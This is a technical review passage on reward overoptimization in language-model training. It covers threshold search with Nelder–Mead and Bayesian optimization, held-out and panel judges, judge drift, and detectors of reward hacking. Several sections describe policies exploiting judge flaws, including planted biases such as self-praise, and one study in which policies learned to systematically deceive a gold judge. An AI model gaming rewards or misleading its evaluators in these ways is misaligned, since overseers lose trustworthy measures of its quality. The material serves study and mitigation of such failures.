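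Composite rewards can also fail before any component reaches its proxy point. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies rewards added together with fixed weights. Even if every component is meaningful, the sum can steer training toward the components that are easiest to improve or give the most frequent signal. A policy might then do well on an easy component while barely improving on a difficult one, which would leave part of the range of scores unmeasured in a joint sweep.

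Researchers who use constrained training with learned components have mostly obtained their thresholds in other ways. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* takes them as given, as minimum levels of performance. In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026), the experiment uses a public dataset of preferences about helpfulness and safety and sets the helpfulness threshold by a fixed rule:

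$$\text{threshold} = \text{starting average} + 0.7 \times (\text{greedy average} - \text{starting average})$$

The greedy average is the score of a policy that always picks the response the reward model rates higher. If the starting average were 1.0 and the greedy average 4.0, the threshold would be 3.1. The rule is easy to apply and always sets a target within the reward model's range. But it uses only the reward model's scores, so two helpfulness models with the same starting and greedy averages would get the same threshold, even if one had a proxy point of 2.0 and the other 3.8.

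## Searching for thresholds within one training run

Fitting a joint surface took ten training runs before the constrained run could start. Moskovitz and colleagues also tried to find the thresholds during the constrained run. Their program trains the policy to one pair of thresholds, checks the evaluation score, picks a new pair, and continues training from there. It picks the pairs with Nelder–Mead, a 1965 optimization method that only needs to compare scores.

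### Why there is no gradient to follow

Let F(θ) be the evaluation score of a policy after constrained training has brought its components to the thresholds θ. The search tries to maximize F, but it can't follow a gradient as policy training does, because there is no practical way to calculate how a small change in each threshold affects F. A threshold changes a Lagrange multiplier, the multiplier changes the weight on one component over many updates, and the program queries the evaluation score only after those updates. HedgeTune could calculate a slope because one labeled batch can be reweighted to give the result for every n, whereas here every pair of thresholds needs its own training.

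Training to two neighboring settings and comparing the scores doesn't help much either, because if the settings differ by only 0.01, the change in F can easily be smaller than the measurement error.

Reward weights can be easier to adjust than thresholds. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) describes a method that uses gradients to update the weights on accuracy, clarity and conciseness throughout training, and it outperformed several fixed weightings. Gradients are available because the components themselves supply the training reward, whereas an occasional outside evaluation provides only a score, with no gradient.

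### One step of Nelder–Mead

With two components, Nelder–Mead keeps three threshold pairs, which form the corners of a triangle. (With N components there are N + 1 corners, and the shape is called a simplex.) Each round tries to replace the worst corner with a better one, usually on the opposite side of the triangle. The inequalities in the paper's pseudocode are for minimizing, so the steps below reverse them to maximize the evaluation score.

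1. Order the corners by score. Call the worst one w, and let c be the centroid, or average, of the others.
2. Reflect the worst corner through the centroid to get r = c + 1(c − w). Train the policy to r and score it. If r beats the second-worst corner but not the best, it replaces w.
3. If r beats the best corner, expand further in the same direction to e = c + 2(r − c). If e also beats the old best corner, e replaces w. Otherwise r does.
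4. If r doesn't beat the second-worst corner, contract to k = c + 0.5(w − c), which is halfway between the centroid and the worst corner. If k beats w, it replaces w.
5. If k fails too, shrink the triangle by moving every corner except the best halfway toward the best, then train to the new corners and score them.

Moskovitz's team used the standard coefficients of 1, 2, 0.5 and 0.5 without tuning them. *Data-driven calibration of a two-dimensional traffic flow model* (2026) uses the same values.

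Suppose the current corners, written as (intent, METEOR), are (0.46, 0.20) with a score of 0.63, (0.44, 0.18) with 0.58, and (0.42, 0.22) with 0.50. These scores are invented. The centroid of the best two is (0.45, 0.19), and reflecting the worst corner through it gives (0.48, 0.16). The score there determines the next move:

| Score at the reflected pair (0.48, 0.16) | Next move |
|---|---|
| Above 0.63 | Train to the expanded pair (0.51, 0.13). If it scores above 0.63, it replaces (0.42, 0.22). If not, the reflected pair does. |
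| Above 0.58 and up to 0.63 | The reflected pair replaces (0.42, 0.22). |
| 0.58 or below | Train to the contracted pair (0.435, 0.205). If it scores above 0.50, it replaces (0.42, 0.22). If not, shrink the triangle. |

Shrinking would keep (0.46, 0.20) and move the other corners to (0.45, 0.19) and (0.44, 0.21). Each round therefore requires training to between one and four new pairs.

The pseudocode has a small flaw in the expansion step. If the reflected pair scored 0.68 and the expanded pair 0.64, it would keep the expanded pair because 0.64 beats the old best of 0.63. Comparing the two new pairs with each other would avoid this without any extra evaluations.

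### Practical rules

Moving from one pair to the next can mean lowering a component's score. To reach (0.48, 0.16) in the example, the policy has to match the speaker's intent more often and the reference wording less closely. A constraint that only sets a minimum would not lower METEOR, so the search would score the wrong pair. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore used exact targets, with multipliers that can become negative to lower a score.

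One of three other rules they found important was to place the corners of the first triangle near the starting policy's own scores, with small random changes. When they drew the corners from the whole range of scores, Nelder–Mead proposed pairs of scores that the policy couldn't reach.

They also limited training for each pair to an eighth of the whole run, because most of the run otherwise went to difficult targets. When a pair reached that limit, the program scored the policy even if it hadn't reached the target, which can mislead the search. If the target is (0.51, 0.13) and the policy gets stuck at (0.48, 0.17), the program records that policy's quality under (0.51, 0.13), and the triangle may stretch toward thresholds that no policy can reach. Recording the quality under the average scores the policy actually achieved would fix this.

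The last rule saves training: if a proposed pair is within 5% of an earlier one on both components, the program reuses the earlier score. But this limits how precisely the search can locate a peak. In the worked example, both corners created by shrinking are within 5% of (0.46, 0.20), with their METEOR values exactly at the limit, so both would get its score of 0.63 without any training. All three corners would then be tied, and a program that stops when the scores are close together would stop there.

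### One run in place of eleven

The search run lasted 256,000 steps, or 200 policy updates. The other methods each needed ten preliminary runs of 128,000 steps, to choose fixed weights or locate the proxy points, and then a final run of the same length, for a total of 1,408,000 steps. The search used 18% as many steps. It took about 20 hours on one GPU, compared with 88 to 110 hours for eleven ordinary runs, and Moskovitz and colleagues report that it still reached strong evaluation scores.

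Searching within one run saves compute more than waiting time. Ten preliminary runs can run in parallel on ten GPUs, so the sweep and its final run could also finish in about 20 hours. A Nelder–Mead search has to evaluate one pair of thresholds before it can choose the next.

The search also needs far fewer evaluations. The fitted surface used 200 measurements, while the search needs only eight if every pair takes its full eighth of the run. With human raters and the earlier figure of 4,200 comparisons per checkpoint, that would be about 34,000 comparisons instead of 840,000. But eight pairs allow very little searching, since the first triangle uses three and the other five might cover only two or three rounds. If the policy reaches some pairs quickly, there is time to test more.

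The paper gives three caveats. The search can stop at a local maximum, as it did in one of the plotted runs, although other runs found the highest point of the fitted surface. The range of reachable threshold pairs was small, so the first triangle may already have contained a reasonable one. The main experiment also had only two components. The paper doesn't compare the search with scoring eight random pairs near the starting policy and keeping the best, so it doesn't show how much Nelder–Mead itself contributed.

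The researchers also tried adding a third component, BLEU. They gave ordinary training 15 tuning runs, and the search beat it using a third as many steps in total. If all the runs had the usual length, the search used about 680,000 steps, or 2.7 times the budget for two components. The test was also easy. BLEU and its near-duplicate SacreBLEU make up a third of the evaluation score, so a BLEU component is unlikely to have a clear proxy point for the search to find.

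Nelder–Mead can fail to find even a local maximum. *Derivative-free optimization methods* (2019) describes a function of two variables on which it settles at a point that is neither a local maximum nor a local minimum. Known remedies include restarting the method when progress stalls and embedding it in an algorithm that provably converges, but either would use up some of the few settings that can be tested in a single run.

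The search can also miss a point during training when the policy's quality is high. The researchers measured quality more often for their plots than the search did, and in one run they saw it peak while the policy was moving toward the next pair of thresholds. Measuring quality along the way and saving the best checkpoint would catch such peaks but would require more evaluations.

### Noise can reverse the order of the corners

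Methods like Nelder–Mead generally use the ranking of points and ignore how far apart their scores are, as *Simulation optimization* (2017) points out. A tiny difference can therefore change the next move as much as a large one. If each measured score has a standard error of 0.02, the chance of ranking two settings in the wrong order is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\text{true difference}}{0.02\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

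where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For true scores of 0.63 and 0.58 the chance is 4%. For 0.63 and 0.61 it is 24%, and for 0.63 and 0.625 it is 43%, which is close to a coin toss.

Suppose the true score at the reflected pair (0.48, 0.16) is 0.60, so this pair should replace the worst corner. Even if the other three scores are exact, its measured score has a 16% chance of falling below 0.58, which triggers a contraction, and a 7% chance of exceeding 0.63, which triggers an expansion.

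The problem gets worse as the search nears a peak, because the flat top, which also makes human ratings expensive, leaves little difference between the corners' true scores. The program also never measures a pair twice, so a corner that scored well by luck keeps its high score, and the search can contract around it.

*Comparing the Finite-Time Performance of Simulation-Optimization Algorithms* (2017) used a version of Nelder–Mead that Barton and Ivey had modified for noisy scores. A designer could also rescore the best corner before shrinking the triangle, or act on a difference between scores only if it exceeds a set minimum.

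A newer method for tuning training settings uses such a margin. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) trained eight copies of a model in parallel and periodically compared their validation scores. Because these scores are noisy, the program changes a copy's settings only if the copy is in the bottom quarter and trails the best by more than a set amount. The program replaces the copy's weights with those of a stronger copy only if the gap is larger still.

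### Reaching the same thresholds early or late

Nelder–Mead assumes that F depends only on the thresholds. In a single run, F also depends on the policy's earlier training. A policy that reaches (0.48, 0.16) after 30,000 steps has changed less than one that gets there after 200,000 steps and five other targets, and the two can write different responses with the same average scores. Earlier experiments give reasons to expect this dependence. Dai's team saw gold scores keep changing while the proxy score stayed near its threshold, and Wolf's team found that a better reward model didn't repair a policy that had already overoptimized.

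Suppose a policy trained directly toward (0.48, 0.16) would score 0.60. If training toward earlier targets first has lowered quality by 0.03, the policy scores 0.57 and the triangle contracts. If the extra training has raised quality by 0.04, it scores 0.64 and the triangle expands. The search can therefore make opposite moves for the same pair, depending only on when the policy reaches it. Because the older corners keep their original scores, a gradual decline in quality favors them over new points, while a gradual improvement favors the new points.

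Xu and colleagues reduce this bias by comparing copies only at similar amounts of accumulated training time. They also tested whether settings found during training work from the beginning. After tuning eight copies on a mixture of reasoning tasks, they combined the copies' final settings and used them to train eight new models from scratch. The new models did better than models with the original settings but worse than the eight tuned copies. In another experiment, the learning rate rose early in training and then fell, so no single value was best throughout.

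These experiments tuned settings such as the learning rate and batch size, not reward thresholds. The population could also copy weights from its strongest members, which probably accounts for part of the gap. Still, the results make it risky to assume that thresholds from the end of a search would work in a new run. A designer who only wants a good model can use the best checkpoint from the search, but one who wants to reuse the thresholds should test them in a fresh constrained run.

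Starting every trial from the same policy removes the effect of training in earlier trials. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) did this in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, a search over 50 reward functions for grade-school math. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model for 500 steps on each function, with a fresh set of trainable weights each time. Another language model wrote the functions as short programs. The whole search took about 40 hours on one consumer GPU.

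Fresh starts don't remove noise, however. The best combination of rewards had an F1 score (which balances precision and recall) of 0.795, but retraining it with three random seeds gave 0.785 ± 0.013. The researchers found no statistically significant differences among the combinations with five or more added rewards. They also ranked candidates on the same test questions they used to report results, so the winning score is probably somewhat too high.

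### Bayesian optimization

Moskovitz and colleagues suggest Bayesian optimization as an alternative to Nelder–Mead. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to all the scores so far. For any pair of thresholds, the model gives a predicted score m and a standard deviation s that expresses how uncertain the prediction is. A second formula uses both numbers to choose the next pair. A common choice is the expected improvement over the best score so far, b:

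$$EI = (m - b)\,\Phi(z) + s\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{m - b}{s}$$

where φ is the normal density. With b = 0.63, a pair near the best corner might have a prediction of 0.64 with an uncertainty of 0.01, for an expected improvement of 0.011. A pair in an unexplored area might have a prediction of only 0.62 but an uncertainty of 0.05, for an expected improvement of 0.015. The program would try the second pair, which gives it a way to leave a local maximum.

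The model can also allow for measurement error by treating each score as a noisy reading of a smooth surface, so one lucky result counts for less if nearby results are lower. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) describes a way to do this for pass rates, in a search over a language model's weights. The method starts by treating all pass rates as equally likely, then updates this with the observed results. If a policy won 60 of 100 comparisons, the estimated win rate would be 59.8%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. A logit transformation then stretches the scale so that it no longer ends at 0% and 100%.

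Path dependence remains a problem unless the model includes the training step as another input, which takes more data to fit. Bayesian optimization can also propose successive pairs that are far apart, so the policy spends much of the run moving between them. Moskovitz's team chose a local method to limit training spent this way. A run also has room for only about eight settings, which is little data for fitting a statistical model.

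### Later searches over reward weights

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a Bayesian search over constraint thresholds for a language model. The closest work tunes reward weights. In *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) spread a reward model's score for each response over its individual tokens. They estimated each token's contribution with the explanation methods SHAP and LIME, and searched for the best weights for combining these estimates with the original reward.

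The search had 25 trials of 80 training samples each. The first five trials used weights spread evenly over the possible range, and a Gaussian process chose the weights for the rest, using a form of expected improvement designed for noisy scores. Trials resumed from the best checkpoint so far, so weights tried later benefited from earlier training. A full training run with the chosen weights followed.

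The results were mixed. GPT-4 Turbo compared the trained models' responses with those of the model before reinforcement learning. Tuning the weights raised the LIME version's win rate from 54.4% to 57.6% on one dataset of helpfulness preferences, but lowered it from 59.2% to 56.7% on UltraFeedback. Mixing SHAP and LIME gave the highest win rate on UltraFeedback, 64.8%, but adding a third source of token scores reduced this to 59.6%.

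This kind of search couldn't locate a proxy point, because Koo and colleagues chose the weights by the reward model's own average score on validation prompts. A search that maximizes this score can keep raising it after true quality starts to fall. In their UltraFeedback results, the version with the second-highest reward score had the lowest win rate, 51.1%. Finding thresholds would require a separate measure of quality in the outer loop.

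Bayesian optimization can also need many more trials than these. *EMORL* (Kong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained separate models for reflection, empathy and fluency in counseling replies, then searched for the best weights to combine them. Bayesian optimization took about 1,034 evaluations to find weights similar to those from a simpler grid search, which took 135. The grid search tested 27 combinations in each of five rounds, narrowing its range to the most promising region between rounds. Each evaluation took little compute because the models were already trained and only had to generate text. Testing a threshold setting can take up to 32,000 training steps, so even 135 evaluations could take 4.3 million steps, about three times the total for the ten-run sweep and its final run.

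## Held-out judges in place of gold labels

In a standard sweep, the gold model labels the reward model's training data and later grades the policy, so any mistake the two models share stays hidden. A held-out judge grades the policy's outputs at checkpoints but never supplies the training reward, and ideally did not label the training data either. It is usually a large language model that is practical to run on a thousand responses every few steps, but not on every response in training. Such a judge makes it easy to plot quality over a whole run. Whether the plot peaks where true quality does depends on how the judge's errors change as the policy changes.

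### Splitting the preference data

In an early version that needed no stronger model, Bai and colleagues split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, against one reward model and scored them with the other throughout training. To make the two models' scores comparable, they subtracted from each model's scores its average on a shared set of several thousand samples.

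The two scores agreed closely at first. After about 150,000 training samples they diverged, and the reward model used in training gave the higher average. Separately, policies trained against smaller reward models eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter held-out model.

A simple breakdown shows which errors this method can find:

$$\text{training score} = Q + S + E_1, \qquad \text{held-out score} = Q + S + E_2$$

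Here Q is true quality, S is the error that both models learn from habits common to all the raters, and $E_1$ and $E_2$ are errors specific to each half of the data. The gap between the scores is $E_1 - E_2$. It reveals the inflation of $E_1$ during training, but it misses S, which cancels out. For example, two reward models trained on data that favors evasive refusals would both reward evasion. Bai and colleagues warn that the two models may fail in the same ways.

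The estimate of the proxy point is the training score at which the held-out score stops rising, not the one at which the two scores separate. If the training score gains 0.5 and the held-out score gains 0.3, the gap has grown but the policy may still be improving. The estimate applies only to a reward model trained on half the data. More data usually moves the peak later, so a model trained on all the comparisons probably has a higher proxy point.

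### Human and simulated raters

*AlpacaFarm* (2023) introduced a simulator that replaces crowdworkers with language models. One experiment compared three sources of preferences. Each source supplied the comparisons for training a reward model and graded the policies optimized against that model. The variability column gives the average error of a single annotation measured against a majority vote.

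| Source of preferences | Variability | Did quality peak and then fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 | Yes |
| A pool of simulated annotators, with random label errors added for training | 0.43 in training, 0.26 in grading | Yes |
| A single GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | No |

The crowdworkers' curve shows that human ratings can peak in general instruction following as well as in summarization, although the reward model again scored overall preference rather than a separate component.

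Choosing a judge by its agreement with people can be misleading, as the GPT-4 result shows. One of the GPT-4 prompts matched the majority vote of three people 68% of the time, compared with 65% for the simulated pool and 66% for another person. Yet the single GPT-4 annotator showed no peak, and a developer relying on it would have concluded that much longer optimization was safe. *AlpacaFarm* attributes the difference partly to consistency, because variable labels produce a worse reward model, which leaves more errors for the policy to exploit.

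When people graded the models, the policy trained on GPT-4's preferences had a higher win rate than the starting model, 50% against 44%. But they graded only one of its checkpoints, so their ratings don't show whether its quality had already peaked.

The simulated pool cost $12 per 1,000 comparisons, compared with $300 for crowdworkers. It ranked finished training methods in nearly the same order as people, with two exceptions. People slightly preferred the policy trained by reinforcement learning to ChatGPT, with win rates of 55% and 53% against a common reference, while the simulated judges put ChatGPT ahead by 61% to 47%. Neighboring checkpoints usually differ much less than finished methods, so they are harder to rank correctly.

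### A cheap judge for training and a stronger one for grading

Many developers now replace the learned reward model with a language model that grades each response against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for the prompt. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used this reward to train Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions. GPT-4o mini supplied the training reward. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy's answers to a separate set of questions. Claude cost at least 20 times as much per token, which made it too expensive to grade every training response.

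| 8-billion-parameter policy | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation prompts | 1,000 | 368 |
| Stronger judge's highest score | 31.2%, near step 240 | 67.5%, near step 200 |
| Stronger judge's average over steps 400–600 | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| Training judge's average on the training prompts, steps 400–600 | 98.0% | 94.8% |

On the medical evaluation, the training judge's score kept rising, to 72%, after the stronger judge's score had peaked. On science, the stronger judge's score had fallen about 22 points from its peak by step 600. At that step, 41.5% of the medical criteria passed with GPT-4o mini but failed with Claude, and only 2.5% did the reverse.

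The science decline is too large to be sampling noise, but the medical peak is less certain. If scores have a standard deviation of 30 points across prompts, an average over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about one point. The three-point decline appears at many later checkpoints, so it is probably real, but the peak could easily be several checkpoints away from step 240. Nearly every setting had only one training run, so nobody knows how much the peak moves between seeds.

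A constraint threshold taken from such a curve has to be the training judge's average score on the training prompts at the best checkpoint. Late in the medical run, that judge averaged about 98% on the training prompts and at most 72% on the evaluation prompts. A training average that close to 100% can barely rise further, so setting the threshold one point too high could mean hundreds of extra steps.

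As a remedy, Yang and colleagues leave out a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so that no shortcut earns a reward every time. With about half the criteria removed, the science policy still peaked near step 200, but it then fell 16.4 points with further training instead of 21.5.

### A panel of judges, with and without the rubric

Grading with a panel of judges reduces the effect of any one judge's quirks. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against either a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They then graded checkpoints with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

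Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria for which the policy had just started to get credit and calculated the share, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so most of the newly earned credit was undeserved by the end. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

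HealthBench, a medical benchmark, provided a separate check. The policy trained against the weak judge scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained against the strong judge was still improving at the last checkpoint. With the same prompts and rubrics, replacing the weak judge with the strong one therefore moved the peak beyond the end of the run.

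A strong panel can still measure something other than true quality. When given the rubric, the panel preferred the medical policy trained against the strong judge over its starting model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the starting model on 78.4%. Training had raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded responses for including something, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content.

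A held-out judge, like a gold model, should therefore grade overall quality even when the threshold is for a single component. But the comparison without the rubric covered only the start and end of training, so it doesn't show when overall quality began to fall.

### Training judges with planted biases

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly when a policy starts to exploit its judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made that point measurable by deliberately adding a flaw to the reward. They trained on a judge's ordinary score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response contained a chosen feature, and measured quality by the ordinary score alone.

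The researchers tested four features on two tasks with a 4-billion-parameter policy, which learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. They marked the start of exploitation as the step by which both the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature had crossed set limits. They tried 12 pairs of limits and used the step that came up most often.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Onset in instruction following (odds ratio) | Onset in health questions (odds ratio) |
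|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Step 116 (1.09) | Step 91 (0.91) |
| Blessing phrases | None | Step 68 (1.02) |
| A particular format | Step 301 (0.86) | None |
| Self-praise | Step 478 (0.53) | Step 460 (0.57) |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means the feature was more common in unsuccessful ones. Within each task, features with lower ratios took over later, probably because training for real quality discouraged them. The onset varied by hundreds of steps even though the bonus was always the same size, so the size of a judge's bias is a poor guide to when a policy will exploit it.

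The onset can come before or after the peak in quality, because the ordinary score sometimes leveled off instead of falling. Tests after training confirmed that training with a planted bias lowered quality. On HealthBench, the policy rewarded for self-praise scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for one trained without a planted bias.

One of these tests also shows that a held-out judge can miss the problem. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares responses, the self-praising policy from the instruction-following task scored 10.5 and the policy trained without the bonus scored 8.5, even though the self-praising policy did much worse on a strict test of following instructions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the evaluator favored some of the habits the policy had learned.

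### Predicting which loophole training will find

Judges have many flaws, and a policy exploits only some of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which flaw would come first from two measurements made before training. One is how often the starting policy produces a given kind of bad answer. The other is how often the judge accepts that answer as correct. Multiplying these by the 256 responses in a training step gives the pattern's exposure, the expected number of times per step that it earns a reward:

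$$\text{exposure} = 256 \times P(\text{policy produces it}) \times P(\text{judge accepts it})$$

If 2% of responses contain only an opening brace and the judge accepts 61% of those, the exposure is 3.1. A pattern that appears in 0.5% of responses and is accepted 90% of the time has an exposure of 1.2, so the brace should rank higher even though the judge accepts the other pattern more often when it appears.

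The researchers tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on math problems, where a hidden program could check the answers. They used 14 bad-answer patterns, seven judges and 36 main runs. In all 12 runs where exploitation occurred, the pattern with the highest exposure appeared first. Predictions based on the judge's error rate alone were correct in only six of them. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the time until exploitation began.

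Exploitation happened only on hard problems, which the starting policy solved once or twice in eight attempts. When nearly all the responses to a problem fail, a bad answer that fools the judge scores well above the rest, so training reinforces it much more strongly than it would on an easy problem.

This could tell developers when to start grading checkpoints closely, but it doesn't give the proxy score at which the reward model stops tracking quality. It covers only patterns on the list, and it predicts the first exploit but not the ones that sometimes replace it later. The conditions were also artificial. The starting policy produced these patterns so rarely, in 19 of 174,760 responses, that Lyu and colleagues had to add them to its earlier training data. Three runs without the added patterns showed no exploitation within 300 steps.

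### Whether a fixed bias can bend the curve

Yang and colleagues argue that a judge with a fixed bias would shift the whole quality curve by a constant, so bias can't explain a curve that falls while the training judge's score rises. The argument holds if the judge adds the same error to every checkpoint's average, but a judge with a fixed preference for long answers adds more error as the answers get longer. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for cases where an unchanged judge agrees less with people because the material it grades has changed.

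A short calculation shows how far this can move the peak. Let s be the average score on the component being trained, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let true quality in points out of 100 be

$$Q(s) = q - a(s - s^*)^2$$

It peaks at the proxy point $s^*$, and a larger a means a sharper peak. Suppose the held-out judge's error has a constant part b and a part that grows with s:

$$J(s) = Q(s) + b + cs$$

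Setting the slope of J to zero gives

$$-2a(s - s^*) + c = 0, \qquad s_J = s^* + \frac{c}{2a}$$

The constant b drops out, as Yang and colleagues say, but c moves the peak. Training to the judged peak instead of the true one lowers quality by $c^2/(4a)$.

| Growth in the judge's error from s = 0 to s = 1 (c) | Sharpness of the peak (a) | Shift in the judged peak | True quality lost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
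| 2 | 50 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 50 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.40 | 1.60 |

A small drift does little damage, but a drift four times as large does 16 times as much, and the damage is greatest when the peak is flat. In the earlier example of a gold model that overrated long answers, a and c were both 0.4.

A large enough drift can hide a peak. If the true peak is at s = 0.6 and a is 10, a drift of 8 moves the judged peak to 1.0, the top of the scale, so the judge's curve never turns down. An error that grows faster than linearly can also create a peak. If true quality is 10s, it never falls, but a judge that underrates it by 10s² would score it as 10s − 10s², which peaks at s = 0.5.

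The size of the decline therefore matters when weighing the *Rubric Dropout* results. For true quality to have stayed level on the science questions, Claude's scoring would have had to become about 22 points harsher between steps 200 and 600. That is hard to believe, especially since late responses consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and all of them hit the length limit. On the medical questions, a three-point change in scoring would be enough to explain the decline. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions hold if the judge's bias is constant, but not if it changes with the policy's responses.

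*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) lists an answer's position, its length and the family of the model that wrote it among the known influences on judges' decisions. Using a judge from another model family helps with drift caused by model family, but not with the bias toward longer answers that most judges share.

In the worst case, the policy learns to mislead the held-out judge too. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge and had it label the data for smaller training judges. When the training judges gave a score directly, the scores from the gold judge rose and then fell as usual. When the training judges had been trained on the gold judge's reasoning and reasoned before scoring, the scores from the gold judge rose very high. The policies had learned a systematic way to deceive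 it, which also worked on GPT-4.1. A curve without a peak can therefore mean that the held-out judge has failed. The risk is greatest when the training judge learned from the held-out one, so a developer should keep the two judges' training data separate.

### Checking for drift with a small human sample

People don't need to grade the whole run to detect drift. They only need to check whether the judge's error has changed. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, describe a test that developers could apply to checkpoints as follows:

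1. Have people rate a random sample of responses from an early checkpoint. Fit a curve that converts the judge's scores into expected human ratings.
2. Have people rate a small random sample from each later checkpoint of interest.
3. Subtract the converted judge score from each human rating and average the differences. If the average is clearly different from zero, the judge's error has changed.

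They tested the method on about 5,000 prompts and five policies, with GPT-5 in place of human raters. The average difference was close to zero for three ordinary policies but −0.31 for a deliberately unhelpful one, meaning its converted scores were far too high. The test can therefore catch a gross failure, but detecting drift between two checkpoints on either side of a peak takes more labels, because they differ much less than a normal assistant and a deliberately unhelpful one do.

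The formula for the judged peak shows how many human ratings are needed. Suppose people rate 400 responses from a checkpoint at s = 0.5 and 400 from one at s = 0.9, and the differences between individual human ratings and the judge's have a standard deviation of 25 points. The average difference at each checkpoint then has a standard error of 1.25 points. The change in that average between checkpoints has a standard error of 1.8 points, and dividing by the distance of 0.4 gives a standard error of 4.4 for c.

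The sharpness a can be estimated from the judge's curve, because adding a straight line to a curve doesn't change how strongly it bends. Subtracting c/(2a) from the judged peak gives a corrected estimate of the peak. Its standard error, counting only the uncertainty in c, is 0.04 for a sharp peak (a = 50) and 0.22 for a flat one (a = 10). On the flat curve, an error of 0.22 lowers quality by only half a point.

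With 800 ratings, a developer would have about an 80% chance of detecting a drift of 12. A drift that large would reduce quality by 3.6 points at the flat peak and 0.7 at the sharp one. A drift of 2 would go unnoticed but would do almost no harm. A curve based only on human ratings can require thousands of ratings per checkpoint. This sample is much smaller because the judge does most of the grading and people only measure how its error changes. A third sample near the judged peak would test whether the error grows linearly.

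### Signals that need no second judge

Some warning signs come from the policy or the reward model. Mahmoud and colleagues propose one they call the self-internalization gap. They give the policy the rubric, have it write a response, and calculate how likely it would have been to write the same response without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\log p(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt}) - \log p(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt, rubric})\big]$$

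The gap, averaged per token, is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy comes to write by default the way it would with the rubric in view. In all four main runs, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of when that score peaked. But the training judge's score was still at or near its highest when the runs ended.

In the two runs with a strong training judge, all the peaks were near the end, so agreement was easy. The two runs with a weak judge are the better test. Larger policies gave similar results. But the panel also used the rubric, so its scores could miss the declines in accuracy and relevance that appeared only when the judges graded without it.

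Another signal comes from inside the reward model. Before producing a score, a reward model converts each response into a list of numbers, its internal representation. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained a reward model to keep only information in this list that helps predict preferences. Responses that exploited the reward model then stood out as far from the starting model's responses. The researchers measured this with the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the normal spread of the data in each direction:

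$$d^2 = (h - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)$$

where h is the response's representation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the starting model's representations. If these follow a normal distribution, d² has a known distribution, and the method flags any response whose distance would occur less than 1% of the time by chance. With two numbers per response, the cutoff would be a distance of about 3. The share of flagged responses should start near 1% and rise as the policy exploits the reward model.

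The pattern held across four language models and 15 datasets, and Miao and colleagues suggest using the share of flagged responses to decide when to stop training. But distance measures only how unusual a response is, so a policy that found an excellent new way of answering could also be flagged. The validation also relied on a judge, GPT-4, to identify the responses that counted as exploitation. The method can signal exploitation, but it doesn't show where quality peaks. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) develops the idea by training one model to find exploits and another to detect them from the reward model's internal representations. The second model then reduces the reward for suspicious responses.

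Wang and colleagues built an agent that searches training logs for the point where a shortcut took hold. It reads the policy's responses and their scores and compares early and late steps, without being told which bias the researchers planted. The best version was off by an average of 20 steps across the six runs, and by 7 steps or less in four of them. All six runs contained exploitation, so the comparison doesn't measure false alarms. The agent is still a language model making judgments, but it looks for a change in behavior and doesn't have to rate quality at each checkpoint.

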